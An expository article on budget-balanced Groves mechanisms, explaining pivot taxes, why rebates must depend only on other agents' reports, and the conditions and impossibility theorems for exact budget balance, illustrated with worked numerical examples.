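# Budget-balanced Groves taxes: returning pivot payments to the agents by using other agents' reports

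## Groves payments, the pivot tax and the money left over

A Groves payment, or Groves tax, is a sum that a member of a group pays or receives when the group makes a common decision based on what its members say each option is worth to them. The idea belongs to mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to write rules that lead to good collective results when people have private information and interests of their own. It is named after the economist Theodore Groves, who worked out the general form around 1970, and it applies to public projects, auctions and the division of resources inside a firm. Under a Groves tax, each member does best by being honest, whatever the others do. But the payments usually do not add up to zero, so money leaves the group or has to come in from outside. Budget-balanced Groves taxes are attempts to return that money to the members without spoiling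 the incentive to be honest. Most of them calculate each member's refund from the other members' statements alone.

### The decision and an example

A group of n agents must choose one decision d. Agent i assigns a monetary value v_i(d) to each possible decision, and nobody else can observe that value. If the agent also pays t_i, its utility is v_i(d) − t_i, a form called quasi-linear utility. A negative t_i means that the agent receives money.

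Quasi-linear utility rules out income effects, so an agent's wealth doesn't affect how much it would pay for one decision over another. *A New and Superior Process for Making Social Choices* (Tideman and Tullock, 1976) describes a voter for whom this fails. The voter would pay 22 dollars to have option B instead of C, and 32 dollars to have A instead of B, but only 50 dollars to have A instead of C, because someone who has just paid 22 dollars is poorer. Under quasi-linear utility, the last amount would be 54 dollars, the sum of the first two. The distortion is mild when the amounts are small relative to people's incomes, but it grows as they get larger.

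The efficient decision maximises the sum of the agents' values, and S denotes this maximum sum, called the maximum welfare. With quasi-linear utility, payments between agents cancel out, so the group's total utility equals the sum of the values minus any money that leaves the group.

Now suppose that three neighbours share a courtyard whose lights cost nothing to run, and must choose the number of hours y for which the lights stay on each evening. Agent i's value is

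v_i(y) = θ_i y − y²/2, with θ = (6, 3, 0).

This value peaks at y = θ_i, the agent's favourite level. Agent 1 wants six hours, agent 2 wants three and agent 3 wants none. The three values sum to 9y − 3y²/2, which peaks at y = 3, the average of the favourites. There the agents' values are 13.5, 4.5 and −4.5, and S = 13.5.

Finding this level requires knowing the θ's, and the neighbours have reason to lie about them. Suppose the group asks for everyone's θ, sets the level to the average and charges nothing. If the other two are honest, agent 1 can claim a θ of 15, which raises the level to six hours and its own value from 13.5 to 18. Agent 3 can claim −9 and get the lights switched off.

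### The Groves payment

Let m_i be agent i's report, a stated valuation that may or may not be the true one. The group chooses the decision d* that maximises the sum of the reported values, and agent i then pays

t_i = h_i(m_{-i}) − Σ_{j≠i} m_j(d*).

Here m_{-i} stands for the reports of everyone except i. Agent i receives the sum on the right, which is the total value the others report for the chosen decision. The Groves term h_i is a charge that may depend in any way on the others' reports but not on i's own.

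The proof that honesty is best takes a few lines. Agent i's utility is

v_i(d*) + Σ_{j≠i} m_j(d*) − h_i(m_{-i}).

Agent i's report cannot change h_i, so the agent cares only about making the sum of the first two terms as large as possible. The report affects those terms only through the choice of d*. The group picks the decision that maximises m_i(d) + Σ_{j≠i} m_j(d). If agent i reports m_i = v_i, the group maximises the same sum that the agent wants to maximise, so no other report can lead to a better decision for the agent. This holds whatever the others report, honest or not, so honest reporting is a dominant strategy.

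In the courtyard example, agent 1's utility under a Groves payment is 9y − 3y²/2 − h_1 when the other two agents report honestly. If agent 1 also reports honestly, y = 3 and its utility is 13.5 − h_1. If it claims 15, y = 6 and its utility is 0 − h_1. The exaggeration previously raised agent 1's utility by 4.5 and now lowers it by 13.5.

For most purposes, only Groves payments give efficient decisions in dominant strategies. Laffont and Green (1977), in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, proved that the rules with this property are exactly the ones Groves proposed. Their proof relied on a very large set of admissible valuations. Holmström (1979), in *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains*, showed that the result also holds on much smaller sets, including every convex one, where a mixture of two admissible valuations is again admissible.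 The courtyard valuations form a convex set.

The reason is easy to see in the courtyard case. Any payment rule fits the Groves formula if h_i may also depend on i's own report. Agent i's utility is then the group's total minus h_i. For every true θ_i, the group's total peaks, with slope zero, when the agent reports θ_i. If honesty is to maximise the agent's utility too, the slope of h_i in the agent's own report must also be zero there. This must hold at every possible θ_i, so h_i does not depend on the agent's own report, and the payment is a Groves payment. (Holmström's proof does not assume that h_i is differentiable.) The argument needs valuations that vary continuously, and Holmström notes that counterexamples are easy to construct when each agent has only a discrete set of possible valuations.

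Holmström regarded his theorem as bad news because Groves payments need not sum to zero, and restricting the set of valuations does not usually create alternatives to them. Anyone who wants to return the money while keeping dominant-strategy truthfulness and efficient decisions can adjust only h_i.

### The pivot tax

The best-known choice of h_i is the highest total that the others could reach without agent i. Call it S_{-i}. The payment becomes

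t_i = S_{-i} − Σ_{j≠i} m_j(d*),

which is the amount by which agent i's presence lowers the total value that the others get. An agent whose report leaves the decision where the others would have put it anyway pays nothing. An agent whose report moves the decision is pivotal and pays for the damage, hence the name pivot tax, or Clarke tax. In the courtyard the others could always have chosen d* by themselves, so S_{-i} is at least as large as the sum that follows it, and the tax is never negative.

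The pivot taxes in the courtyard come out as follows.

| Agent | Value at y = 3 | Level the others would choose | Others' total at that level (S_{-i}) | Others' total at y = 3 | Pivot tax | Value minus tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (θ = 6) | 13.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 0 | 2.25 | 11.25 |
| 2 (θ = 3) | 4.5 | 3 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 4.5 |
| 3 (θ = 0) | −4.5 | 4.5 | 20.25 | 18 | 2.25 | −6.75 |
| Sum | 13.5 | | 31.5 | 27 | 4.5 | 9 |

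Agent 2 pays nothing, because the other two would have chosen three hours even without it. Agents 1 and 3 each move the level an hour and a half away from what the other two would choose, in opposite directions, and each pays 2.25. Their payments total 4.5, which none of the three agents may receive.

Several people arrived at this scheme separately. In *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961), William Vickrey imagined a public agency that buys a commodity from all its suppliers and sells it to all its users, on terms that give neither side a reason to misstate its supply or demand. Edward Clarke applied the idea to public goods in *Multipart Pricing of Public Goods* (1971), with a fixed charge for each person and a variable charge for moving the level of the good away from what the others would have chosen. Groves came to the idea from the theory of organisations.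 In his *Incentives in Teams* (1973), the head of a conglomerate pays each division manager the profits expected from all the other divisions, less a constant, so that every manager wants the head to have accurate information. Tideman and Tullock popularised the tax in 1976. By their account, Clarke's papers had made little impression, partly because the idea goes against the instincts of welfare economists and partly because Clarke was hard to read. *Efficient Collective Decision-Making, Marginal Cost Pricing, and Quadratic Voting* (Tideman and Plassmann, 2016) traces the idea from Vickrey to quadratic voting, a later scheme in which the price of casting votes rises with the square of their number.

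Vickrey, Clarke and Groves met the problem of the leftover money in different forms. Vickrey's agency would lose money because removing a seller also removes its goods, which leaves the other traders worse off, so the seller's pivot tax is negative. Vickrey called this deficit the "basic drawback" and looked for cheaper variants, but all those that reduced the cost either required outside knowledge of the right price or gave traders a reason to lie again. Clarke's charges never fall short of the cost of the good and usually exceed it. Groves could ignore the problem because a manager's compensation can be a mere "success indicator", a score on paper, and scores don't have to add up to any particular total.

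### Why the leftover money matters

The surplus is the sum of all the payments, and whether it is a loss depends on who receives it. Suppose three bidders value a painting at 10, 7 and 4. The winner's pivot tax is 7, because without that bidder the painting would have gone to someone who values it at 7. This is the second-price auction that Vickrey proposed. The seller receives the 7, and since the seller's welfare also counts, the payment is a transfer rather than a loss.

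The courtyard has no seller to receive the 4.5. If nobody in the group receives it either, the neighbours' total utility is 9 instead of 13.5, so they lose a third of the value of the right decision. The loss can exceed the gain from deciding well. In Tideman and Tullock's first example, one voter would pay 30 dollars for option A, another would pay 60 for option B, and a third would pay 40 for A. Option A wins by 70 to 60. The pivot taxes are 20, 0 and 30, so the group pays 50 dollars for an improvement worth 10. If the 50 is wasted, the voters would have done better to adopt B without any tax.

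Dividing the money equally among the agents gives each of them a reason to make the surplus larger. In the courtyard, if the other two agents are honest and each neighbour receives a third of the total, agent 1's best report is 8.25, not 6. The lights then stay on for 3.75 hours, and agent 1 ends up with 13.31 instead of the 12.75 it would get by reporting honestly. Tideman and Tullock accepted that the money must be "wasted or given to nonvoters" to keep the incentives exactly right. They added that an equal split would distort very little with more than a hundred or so voters, and suggested in a footnote that pairs of communities might agree to swap their collections.

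Their main reply was that the sums are tiny. They estimated that all the pivot taxes together would equal about one voter's ordinary tax bill, or about 2,000 dollars for a vote on the whole United States federal budget. Clarke had similarly concluded that the excess is at most 0.0005 of the cost of the good when there are more than ten participants and the price assigned to a person typically differs by ten per cent from what the last unit is worth to that person. The courtyard example also gives a small loss for large groups. The taxes there add up to half the sample variance of the θ's, which does not grow with the number of people if the spread of tastes stays the same. With ten neighbours of each type instead of one, the surplus is 3.1 and S is 135, so the loss falls from a third to about 2 per cent.

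So the leftover money is mostly a problem for small groups, such as a committee, a few business partners or three neighbours. There is also an objection of principle that applies to groups of any size. Clarke had assumed that the government could return the excess in a truly lump-sum way, by paying out its expected value before anyone reported a demand. Groves and Ledyard (1977), in *Optimal Allocation of Public Goods*, answered that no such deterministic lump-sum arrangement exists for Clarke's tax. A refund fixed in advance will match the tax revenue only by luck. As long as money is left over, the outcome is not Pareto-optimal, since someone could be better off without anyone else being worse off.

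### Four tests for a payment rule

Economists judge schemes of this kind on efficiency, truthfulness, participation and balance.

A decision is efficient if the group chooses the option with the highest total value. Truthfulness has several grades, and Groves payments meet the most demanding one, dominant-strategy truthfulness. A rule is Bayesian truthful if honesty is best on average for an agent who has correct beliefs about the others and expects them to be honest. Some schemes are designed only so that the efficient decision results from a Nash equilibrium, whether or not the messages are honest. A Nash equilibrium is a set of messages from which no agent gains by changing its own message alone.

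The participation constraint requires that no agent be worse off for taking part, so whether it holds depends on what happens to an agent who stays out. If staying out means no lights and no payments, the pivot tax violates the constraint in the courtyard, because agent 3 ends at −6.75 when it could have had 0. If the other two instead decide without agent 3, they keep the lights on for 4.5 hours and agent 3 loses 10.125, so it does better by taking part. With the pivot tax, taking part is always at least as good as staying out when the others can take the same decisions without the agent. This is because the agent's utility is S − S_{-i}, and S is at least as large as S_{-i} plus the agent's own value for whatever the others would have chosen. Tideman and Tullock compared this to majority rule, where a voter also has to live with what the rest want. They pointed out that a person could lose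 a house under the process if the neighbours wanted a park badly enough, and expected people who use it to want constitutional limits on such proposals.

Exact balance means the payments sum to zero at every profile of reports, or to the cost of the decision if it has one. The weaker condition, no deficit, means they never sum to less than zero, so the scheme never needs an outside subsidy. In the courtyard example, the pivot tax satisfies no deficit but not exact balance.

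### The balance equation

How far a Groves payment is from exact balance follows from adding up the formula over all n agents. Each agent receives the reported values of everybody else, so each agent's reported value appears n − 1 times in the sum, once for every other agent. Hence

Σ_i t_i = Σ_i h_i(m_{-i}) − (n − 1)S(m).

The payments balance exactly if and only if

Σ_i h_i(m_{-i}) = (n − 1)S(m) at every profile of reports m.

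Groves and Ledyard wrote a version of this equation that includes the cost of the good. If each agent pays a fixed share of that cost and each report is read as value net of the share, the same equation applies. The shares pay for the good, and the Groves payments sum to zero.

For the courtyard, (n − 1)S is 2 × 13.5 = 27, so the three Groves terms h_i must add up to 27 for the budget to balance. If every h_i were zero, an outsider would have to pay the neighbours 27 each evening, twice what the lights are worth to them. The pivot terms are 2.25, 9 and 20.25, which add up to 31.5 and so exceed 27 by the 4.5 that went missing.

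Lowering each h_i by a constant 1.5 would balance the budget for these three neighbours without affecting incentives. But the equation must hold for every possible set of reports. If all three neighbours had wanted three hours, no one would have been pivotal, so the pivot taxes would all have been zero and returning 1.5 to each neighbour would have produced a deficit of 4.5. The h_i must therefore vary with the reports so that they always sum to (n − 1)S, even though S depends on all the reports and h_i cannot depend on agent i's own report. Such functions exist only for some families of valuations.

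## Why an agent's tax cannot simply be passed to the next agent

The pivot tax leaves the group with money to return, and the simplest plan is to give each agent's tax to another agent. With the agents numbered around a circle, each agent's tax goes to the next one, and the last agent's goes to agent 1. If t_i is agent i's pivot tax, agent i pays a net t_i − t_{i−1}. Each tax appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the payments sum to zero at every profile of reports, but this scheme removes the incentive to report truthfully.

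### The ring with a single item

*Optimal Decision-Making With Minimal Waste* (Cavallo, 2006) works through a case in which four agents value one item at 10, 8, 5 and 4. The item might be a car that four housemates own together and only one can use on Friday night. The efficient decision gives it to agent 1, who pays a pivot tax of 8, and the others pay nothing. The table shows each agent's utility if the tax leaves the group, if it passes to the next agent in the ring, and if it passes to the next agent after agent 2 has exaggerated its value.

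| Agent | Value | Money leaves the group | Ring, all honest | Ring, agent 2 reports 9.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 9.90 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | | 2 | 10 | 10 |

Agent 1's tax equals the highest report among the other agents, which is agent 2's. Under the ring, agent 2 receives this tax, so it gains a dollar for every extra dollar it reports, as long as its report stays below 10. But agent 2 does not know that the limit is 10. If it reports 10.50, it wins the item, pays 10 to agent 3 and ends with −2 instead of the 8 it would get by reporting truthfully. Its best report depends on what agent 1 reports, so no report is a dominant strategy.

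In this example the exaggeration only moves money, and the agent who values the car most still gets it. If agents 1 and 2 swap values, so that agent 1 values the car at 8 and agent 2 at 10, a false report can also give the car to the wrong agent. An honest agent 2 wins, pays 8 to agent 3 and has a utility of 2. If it reports 7.90 instead, agent 1 wins and pays 7.90 to agent 2. Agent 2's utility rises to 7.90, but the group's total utility falls by 2 because the car goes to agent 1.

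Changing the seating order doesn't help. If agent 4 receives agent 1's tax, agent 4 can raise its report from 4 to 9.90 with the same effect. Returning the tax to the winner makes the car free, so anyone who wants it at all has a reason to claim a very high value.

The ring also rewards misreporting in the courtyard lights example. Agent 2 wants three hours. When everyone is honest, it pays no tax and receives agent 1's tax of 2.25, for a utility of 6.75. If agent 2 instead reports a favourite level of 1.2 hours, the lights stay on for 2.4 hours instead of three, and agent 1's tax rises to 3.24. Agent 2 then pays a tax of 0.36 and loses 0.18 in value from the shorter lighting, but its utility rises to 7.20. The total value falls from 13.5 to 12.96.

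### Sharing the money equally

Splitting the tax equally, which already failed in the courtyard, weakens the temptation to misreport but doesn't remove it. With four housemates, agent 2 receives a quarter of 8, or 2, if it reports honestly, and 2.475 if it reports 9.90. In a vote, a member can also create tax revenue where there was none. Tideman and Plassmann explain that a citizen who shares in the surplus gains by changing a report so that more voters become pivotal. Suppose two voters would pay 30 and 40 dollars for option A, and a third would pay 20 for option B. Option A wins with or without any one of them, so nobody pays. If the third voter claims 60, A still wins, but the other two are now pivotal and pay 20 and 30. The third voter receives a third of that 50 dollars, or 16.67.

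What happens if everyone exaggerates at once? Güth, Ivanova-Stenzel and colleagues (2002), in *Bid Functions in Auctions and Fair Division Games*, looked at heirs or business partners who own an object together, sell it to the highest bidder among them at the second-highest bid, and split the price equally. If the n bidders' values are independent draws from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, and the bidders are risk-neutral, the equilibrium bid of someone with value v is

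b(v) = n/(n + 1) · v + 1/(n + 1).

This is more than v by (1 − v)/(n + 1). With three bidders, someone with a value of 0.5 bids 0.625. Since everyone exaggerates by the same formula, the bids are in the same order as the values, and the object still goes to the person who values it most. This requires every bidder to have the same beliefs about the others and the same attitude to risk, which is a strong assumption for a family dividing an inheritance.

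Güth and colleagues then tested the rule in an experiment with 54 participants, mostly students, in groups of three. The bidder with the highest value got the object in 75.1 per cent of cases, against 83.3 per cent when an outside seller kept the price. The gap appeared in five of the six sessions. However, participants always played the version with the seller first, and the study's main comparison was between first-price and second-price rules. It isn't clear that exaggerated bids caused the gap, because participants with a value of 0.5 most often bid about 0.5 rather than the predicted 0.625, and the average price rose only from 0.549 to 0.571.

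### Why no Groves term repairs the ring

The pivot tax is only one Groves payment, so perhaps a different h_i would make the money safe to pass on. The next agent in the ring, i + 1, receives

t_i = h_i(m_{-i}) − Σ_{j≠i} m_j(d*).

For agent i + 1 to stay honest, this amount must not change with its own report. But the sum on the right, which makes agent i honest, depends on the chosen decision, which depends on everyone's report, including that of agent i + 1. The Groves term h_i may contain m_{i+1}, so it could cancel some of this influence, but not all of it, because the size of the influence also depends on m_i, which h_i may not contain.

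In the car example, let r be agent 2's report, and suppose the other two agents report zero. If agent 1 wins, the others get no value and agent 1 pays h_1(r). If agent 1 loses, it pays h_1(r) − r. Winning therefore adds r to agent 1's payment, which gives it the incentive to report truthfully. Now suppose agent 1's payment must not depend on whether agent 2 reports 5 or 8. When agent 1 reports 10, it wins in both cases, so h_1(5) = h_1(8). When agent 1 reports 1, it loses in both cases, so h_1(5) − 5 = h_1(8) − 8. No function h_1 can satisfy both equations.

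In the courtyard the obstacle is a product. Write m_i for agent i's reported favourite level. Whatever h_1 is, agent 1's payment contains the term −m_1m_2/9, and h_1 cannot remove it because h_1 may not depend on m_1. Agent 2 therefore has a reason to shift its report whenever it receives the whole payment. (Agent 3's report does not appear in that term, which is why splitting a tax into pieces can succeed for valuations like these.)

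### The own-report rule

Money returned to an agent may therefore depend only on the other agents' reports. The agent can't influence such a refund, so it becomes part of the agent's Groves term and truthful reporting remains optimal. Cavallo also proves the converse for the usual sets of valuations: a refund that changes with the receiver's own report cannot be part of a mechanism that is efficient and dominant-strategy truthful. If an agent could collect a larger refund by raising its stated value for some option without changing the decision, it would do so, as in agent 2's move from 8 to 9.90. The rebates that Bailey and Cavallo later proposed follow this restriction, as do current searches for better ones. For example, *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models* (2025) defines each refund in auctions of identical items as a function of the other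 agents' bids alone.

The same logic applies to benefits other than refunds. Tideman and Tullock considered compensating a voter who suffers a large loss when the group picks something else, and concluded that the offer would lead voters to overstate their losses. They also allowed an official to set each person's basic share of the cost of public goods, using any evidence except that person's past votes. Otherwise voters would misreport in one vote to get a smaller share in later ones.

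### Holmström's theorem

Holmström's theorem shows that no payment outside the Groves family makes honesty a dominant strategy when the set of valuations an agent might have is convex or, more generally, smoothly connected. In these cases, the own-report rule can't be relaxed by using a different kind of payment. A set is smoothly connected if, for any two valuations in it, there is a family of valuations v_i(d; y), also in the set, that changes gradually from one to the other as y goes from 0 to 1. The value of each decision must have a derivative with respect to y, and that derivative must stay within a fixed bound for all the decisions that the group would choose along the way. A chain of several such paths is also enough.

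The housemates' valuations meet this condition. An agent's value for the car can move from 5 to 8 along the path 5 + 3y as y goes from 0 to 1. The derivative is 3 if the agent gets the car and 0 if it doesn't, and every value along the path is one the agent could have had.

The proof applies the slope argument from the courtyard example to any such path. The charge in the agent's payment must again have a slope of zero almost everywhere, and the bound on the derivative keeps the charge from changing at the remaining points. So the charge is the same at both ends of the path. Since such a path connects any two valuations, the charge cannot depend on the agent's own report.

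Passing a payment to another agent can work when there are gaps between the possible valuations. Suppose two agents each value an item at either 0 or 10. The higher report wins, agent 1 wins ties, and the winner always pays the other agent 3. The budget balances and the decision is efficient. An agent with a value of 10 gets 7 by winning and 3 by losing, so it has no reason to claim 0. An agent with a value of 0 has no reason to claim 10, which could only make it pay 3 for something worthless. But if values of 4 and 5 are also possible, an agent who values the item at 5 gets 2 by winning and 3 by losing, so it would rather lose to an agent who values it at 4.

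Holmström gave a subtler counterexample, in which the valuations vary continuously but one agent's value has a kink at the decision the group chooses. Honesty remains optimal for that agent even if its Groves payment includes an extra term proportional to its own report, because the agent would lose more from a small lie than it could gain from the term. In this example, the condition fails at only one point for each decision. For most practical problems, though, the valuations form a convex set, so the theorem applies.

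### When two groups exchange their surpluses

A tax can be passed to another agent without harm if the receiver has no influence on the decision that produced it. A designer can arrange this inside a group by leaving the receiver's report out of the decision, but this loses some efficiency. Tideman and Tullock suggested that pairs of communities swap the taxes they collect, which avoids that loss.

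Suppose the courtyard neighbours agree to such a swap with the four housemates. The neighbours collect 4.5 in pivot taxes and the housemates collect 8. Each neighbour then receives a third of the housemates' 8, about 2.67, and each housemate receives a quarter of the neighbours' 4.5, about 1.13. Agent 2 in the house can still push up agent 1's tax, but the extra money goes to the neighbours. The housemates end with a total utility of 6.5 and the neighbours with 17, which add up to 23.5, the full value of both decisions.

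Neither group's budget balances by itself, because the housemates send out 3.5 more than they get back. They are still better off than if the 8 had been wasted, which would have left them only 2. The arrangement also works with more than two groups, so taxes can be passed around a ring of groups even though passing them around a ring of agents fails.

The swap works only if no member's report affects the other group's decision. It fails if someone belongs to both groups, such as a landlord with a room in the house and a flat on the courtyard. It also fails if the two decisions compete for one budget, or if one group's choice matters to the other. If a town's new park also serves people from the next town, an efficient decision must count their values too, so their reports influence the taxes they receive. Nearby towns are the most convenient partners for a swap but also the most likely to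 have this problem.

The groups must also commit before anyone reports. Once the housemates see that they owe 8 and will receive 4.5, they would rather keep their own money. If they expect to do that, they are sharing their own surplus again, so agent 2 gains by exaggerating.

Collusion is still possible under a binding agreement. Agent 2 can raise its report from 8 to 9.90 at no cost as long as agent 1 reports 10, and this sends another 1.90 to the courtyard. A courtyard neighbour could return the favour by distorting a report there, which costs the neighbour little if the distortion is small. Agent 1 and the other neighbours would pay for the deal. Tideman and Tullock conceded that their process, like every other voting process they knew of, was vulnerable to exploitation by coalitions.

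## When exact balance is possible

Dividing the balance equation, Σ_i h_i(m_{-i}) = (n − 1)S(m), by n − 1 gives a condition on the maximum welfare S alone. Exact balance is possible if and only if

S(m) = g_1(m_{-1}) + g_2(m_{-2}) + … + g_n(m_{-n})

for some functions g_i, each of which leaves out agent i's report. Given such functions, the group sets h_i = (n − 1)g_i, and any balanced h_i yield such functions in return. So nobody has to invent a payment rule to find out whether a balanced one exists. It is enough to know S for every combination of valuations that the agents might have.

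The swap between the courtyard neighbours and the housemates easily meets the condition for exact balance. The two decisions are independent, so the maximum welfare of all seven people is the neighbours' S plus the housemates' S, and each group's S depends only on its own members' reports. Exact balance is harder for a single group with one decision, because the group's maximum welfare can depend on everyone's report at once.

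### The alternating sum

It is rarely obvious at a glance whether S splits in this way, but there is an equivalent check. Take any two profiles, a and b, and form all the mixtures in which some agents report as in b and the rest as in a. With n agents there are 2^n mixtures. Add up S over the mixtures in which an even number of agents follow b, and subtract S for those in which an odd number do. S splits if and only if the result is zero for every choice of a and b:

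Σ_{T ⊆ N} (−1)^{|T|} S(b_T, a_{-T}) = 0.

Here N is the set of all agents, T is the set of agents who follow b, and |T| is the number of agents in T. Walker (1980) used a condition of this kind, the "cubical array lemma", in *On the Nonexistence of a Dominant Strategy Mechanism for Making Optimal Public Decisions*. With three agents, the eight mixtures correspond to the corners of a cube.

One direction of the proof follows by cancellation. Suppose S splits into a sum of functions g_i, where g_i does not depend on agent i's report. Pair each mixture in which agent i reports a_i with the one that differs only in that agent i reports b_i. The function g_i has the same value at both, and the two have opposite signs in the alternating sum, so g_i cancels. This holds for every i, so the alternating sum is zero.

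For the other direction, suppose the alternating sum is always zero. Fix a reference profile b, for instance the one in which everybody reports zero, and let a be the actual profile m. The mixture in which nobody follows b is then m itself, and moving all the other terms to the other side gives

S(m) = Σ_{T ≠ ∅} (−1)^{|T|+1} S(b_T, m_{-T}).

In every term on the right, the reference report has replaced the actual report of at least one agent. The term cannot depend on what that agent reported, so it can safely go into that agent's Groves term. If T contains several agents, they share the term equally:

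h_i(m_{-i}) = (n − 1) Σ_{T ∋ i} (−1)^{|T|+1} S(b_T, m_{-T}) / |T|.

No h_i uses agent i's own report. The h_i sum to (n − 1)S(m) because each term appears once for every agent in T, with weight 1/|T|, so the budget balances. The proof therefore also gives the payments.

### The courtyard passes

In the courtyard example, the best level is the average of the θ's, so S = (θ_1 + θ_2 + θ_3)²/6. Expanding the square gives terms such as θ_1² and 2θ_1θ_2. No term contains all three θ's, so S splits into parts that each leave out at least one agent.

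The alternating sum confirms this. Let a be the actual profile (6, 3, 0), and let b be (0, 0, 3), where only agent 3 wants any light.

| Agents who follow b | Profile | S | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (6, 3, 0) | 13.5 | + |
| 1 | (0, 3, 0) | 1.5 | − |
| 2 | (6, 0, 0) | 6 | − |
| 3 | (6, 3, 3) | 24 | − |
| 1 and 2 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | + |
| 1 and 3 | (0, 3, 3) | 6 | + |
| 2 and 3 | (6, 0, 3) | 13.5 | + |
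| All | (0, 0, 3) | 1.5 | − |

The plus terms and the minus terms both add up to 33.

With the all-zero profile as the reference, the construction gives h_1 = 1.5, h_2 = 6 and h_3 = 19.5. These sum to 27, which equals (n − 1)S, and agents 1 and 3 each pay 1.5 to agent 2. The same reasoning applies to any larger group with valuations like these, because each term of an expanded squared sum contains at most two agents' θ's.

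### One item, or one yes-or-no project

No Groves payments balance the budget exactly in the example of the housemates' car. Suppose each agent values an item at either 0 or 1, so that S is 1 if anyone reports 1 and 0 otherwise. Let everyone report 0 in a and 1 in b. Half of the 2^n mixtures of a and b have a minus sign, and S = 1 in all of them. The other half have a plus sign, and S = 1 in all of them except the one where everyone reports 0. The alternating sum is therefore −1 for every number of agents, while exact balance requires it to be 0.

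If 0 and 1 were the only possible values, a rule outside the Groves family might still balance, as with the two agents who could only value an item at 0 or 10. But if every value between 0 and 1 is also possible, Holmström's theorem implies that every efficient and dominant-strategy truthful rule is a Groves rule, so none balances.

Exact balance fails in a similar way for a yes-or-no project. Suppose three people each value a project at either 1 or −2, after paying their share of its cost. The project is worth doing only if all three value it at 1, and then S = 3. In the other seven mixtures S is 0, so nothing cancels the 3. For a larger group of n people, values of 1 and −(n − 1) have the same effect.

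A payment rule that balances the budget on some set of valuations also balances it on every subset. Exact balance is therefore impossible on any domain that contains a pair of profiles with a nonzero alternating sum.

### Why two agents almost always fail

With only two agents, whatever one pays the other must receive, so the ring's problem has no way out. The test becomes

S(b_1, b_2) − S(a_1, b_2) = S(b_1, a_2) − S(a_1, a_2).

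Suppose only agents 1 and 2 lived around the courtyard, so that S = (θ_1 + θ_2)²/4. Exact balance would then require a change in agent 1's report to add the same amount to S whatever agent 2 reports. But raising θ_1 from 3 to 6 adds 11.25 to S if θ_2 is 3 and only 6.75 if θ_2 is 0, so exact balance is impossible.

Laffont and Maskin (1980), in *A Differential Approach to Dominant Strategy Mechanisms*, proved that this happens whenever both agents have some influence on the decision. In their model each agent's valuation v_i(y, θ_i) depends on a single number θ_i from an open interval, and both the valuations and the best level y vary smoothly. Raising θ_1 a little changes S only through agent 1's own value, because a small shift in y has no first-order effect at the optimum. Agent 2's report can alter that gain only by moving y. Working this through gives

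∂²S/∂θ_1∂θ_2 = −V″ · (∂y/∂θ_1) · (∂y/∂θ_2),

where V″ is the second derivative of the total value with respect to y, evaluated at the chosen level. V″ is negative in any ordinary case, so the product can be zero only if one of the agents has no effect on y. In the two-person courtyard it is 2 × ½ × ½ = ½. Balance with two agents therefore needs something degenerate, such as a domain in which every possible valuation peaks at the same level. The group can then always choose that level and charge nothing.

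### The test with derivatives

For n agents, Laffont and Maskin's condition amounts to

∂ⁿS/∂θ_1 ∂θ_2 … ∂θ_n = 0 at every profile.

The derivative is the alternating sum for two profiles very close together. Integrating it over a box of profiles gives the alternating sum over the box's corners, up to sign.

The derivative makes it quick to check a family of valuations. Take v_i = y − θ_i y², where θ_i is positive and measures how fast agent i's marginal value falls as y rises. The best level is n/(2Σθ), and S = n²/(4Σθ). No derivative of 1/Σθ is zero, so balance is impossible for any number of agents. Laffont and Maskin list several other families that fail, including θ_i log y − y. They conjectured that "the quadratic case is the only nontrivial case which permits balance".

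The conjecture holds for some groups of three but not for larger groups. Liu and Tian (1999), in *A characterization of the existence of optimal dominant strategy mechanisms*, found further families that balance and described them using polynomials of order less than n − 1. The connection to polynomials is easiest to see when v_i = θ_i y − c(y), with the same function c for everyone. Then S depends only on the sum x of the θ's, and the slope of S in x is the chosen level y. The nth derivative of S is therefore zero exactly when y is a polynomial in x of degree n − 2 or less.

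Exact balance with three agents requires y to be a linear function of x, which gives the courtyard's quadratic valuations. With four agents, y can also be quadratic in x. For example, if v_i = θ_i y − (2/3)y^{3/2}, with positive θ's, four agents choose y = (x/4)² and S = x³/48. Each term in the expansion of x³ contains at most three different θ's, so S can be written as a sum of four functions that each omit one agent's θ. This is impossible with three agents because the expansion then includes the product of all three θ's.

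### The impossibility theorems

The impossibility results began with trade rather than public goods. In 1972 Leonid Hurwicz showed that no rule for exchanging goods between two traders is always truthful and efficient and leaves neither of them worse off. Laffont and Maskin cite a paper he presented at an Econometric Society congress in Toronto in 1975, along with work by Green and Laffont and by Walker, for "different proofs of the nonexistence of balanced Groves mechanisms". Groves and Martin Loeb found balanced payments for the courtyard's quadratic valuations in 1975, so all these proofs must assume a wider domain of valuations.

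Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont published their proof in French in 1977, and the usual reference is now their book *Incentives in Public Decision Making* (1979). Their theorem allows an agent to attach any value to any option. On this domain it follows from the yes-or-no project, because agents might have the values 1 and −(n − 1). Nath and Sandholm (2019), in *Efficiency and budget balance in general quasi-linear domains*, extended the result to valuations within fixed bounds.

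These theorems rule out Groves payments that balance at every profile. But balance might still fail at only a few profiles, so Walker asked how common the failure is. He showed that, for a broad class of problems with public and private goods and quasi-linear utility, the outcomes of any truthful rule fail to be Pareto-optimal "virtually everywhere". The Gibbard-Satterthwaite impossibility theorem on truthful choice does not apply to these problems, because it assumes that people may rank the options in any order.

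*On the Generic Nonoptimality of Dominant-Strategy Allocation Mechanisms* (Hurwicz and Walker, 1990) extended this to economies in which people only trade goods. The result holds when the economy is "indecomposable", meaning that the participants cannot be divided into groups that have no possible conflict of interest with each other. The neighbours and the housemates together are decomposable, which is why their swap works. In an indecomposable economy, every continuous rule that makes truth a dominant strategy gives non-optimal results on an open dense set of preference profiles. Exchange economies with any number of consumers and goods are indecomposable, and so are economies with public goods. The result also covers rules under which people send messages other than their preferences, as long as everyone has a dominant strategy.

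### What "generic" means

A set of profiles is dense if every profile has members of the set arbitrarily close to it, and open if every member has a small neighbourhood that lies entirely inside the set. So "generic" in Hurwicz and Walker's theorem means that if a rule works perfectly at one profile, an arbitrarily small change in preferences can make it fail, and it will then keep failing under all sufficiently small further changes.

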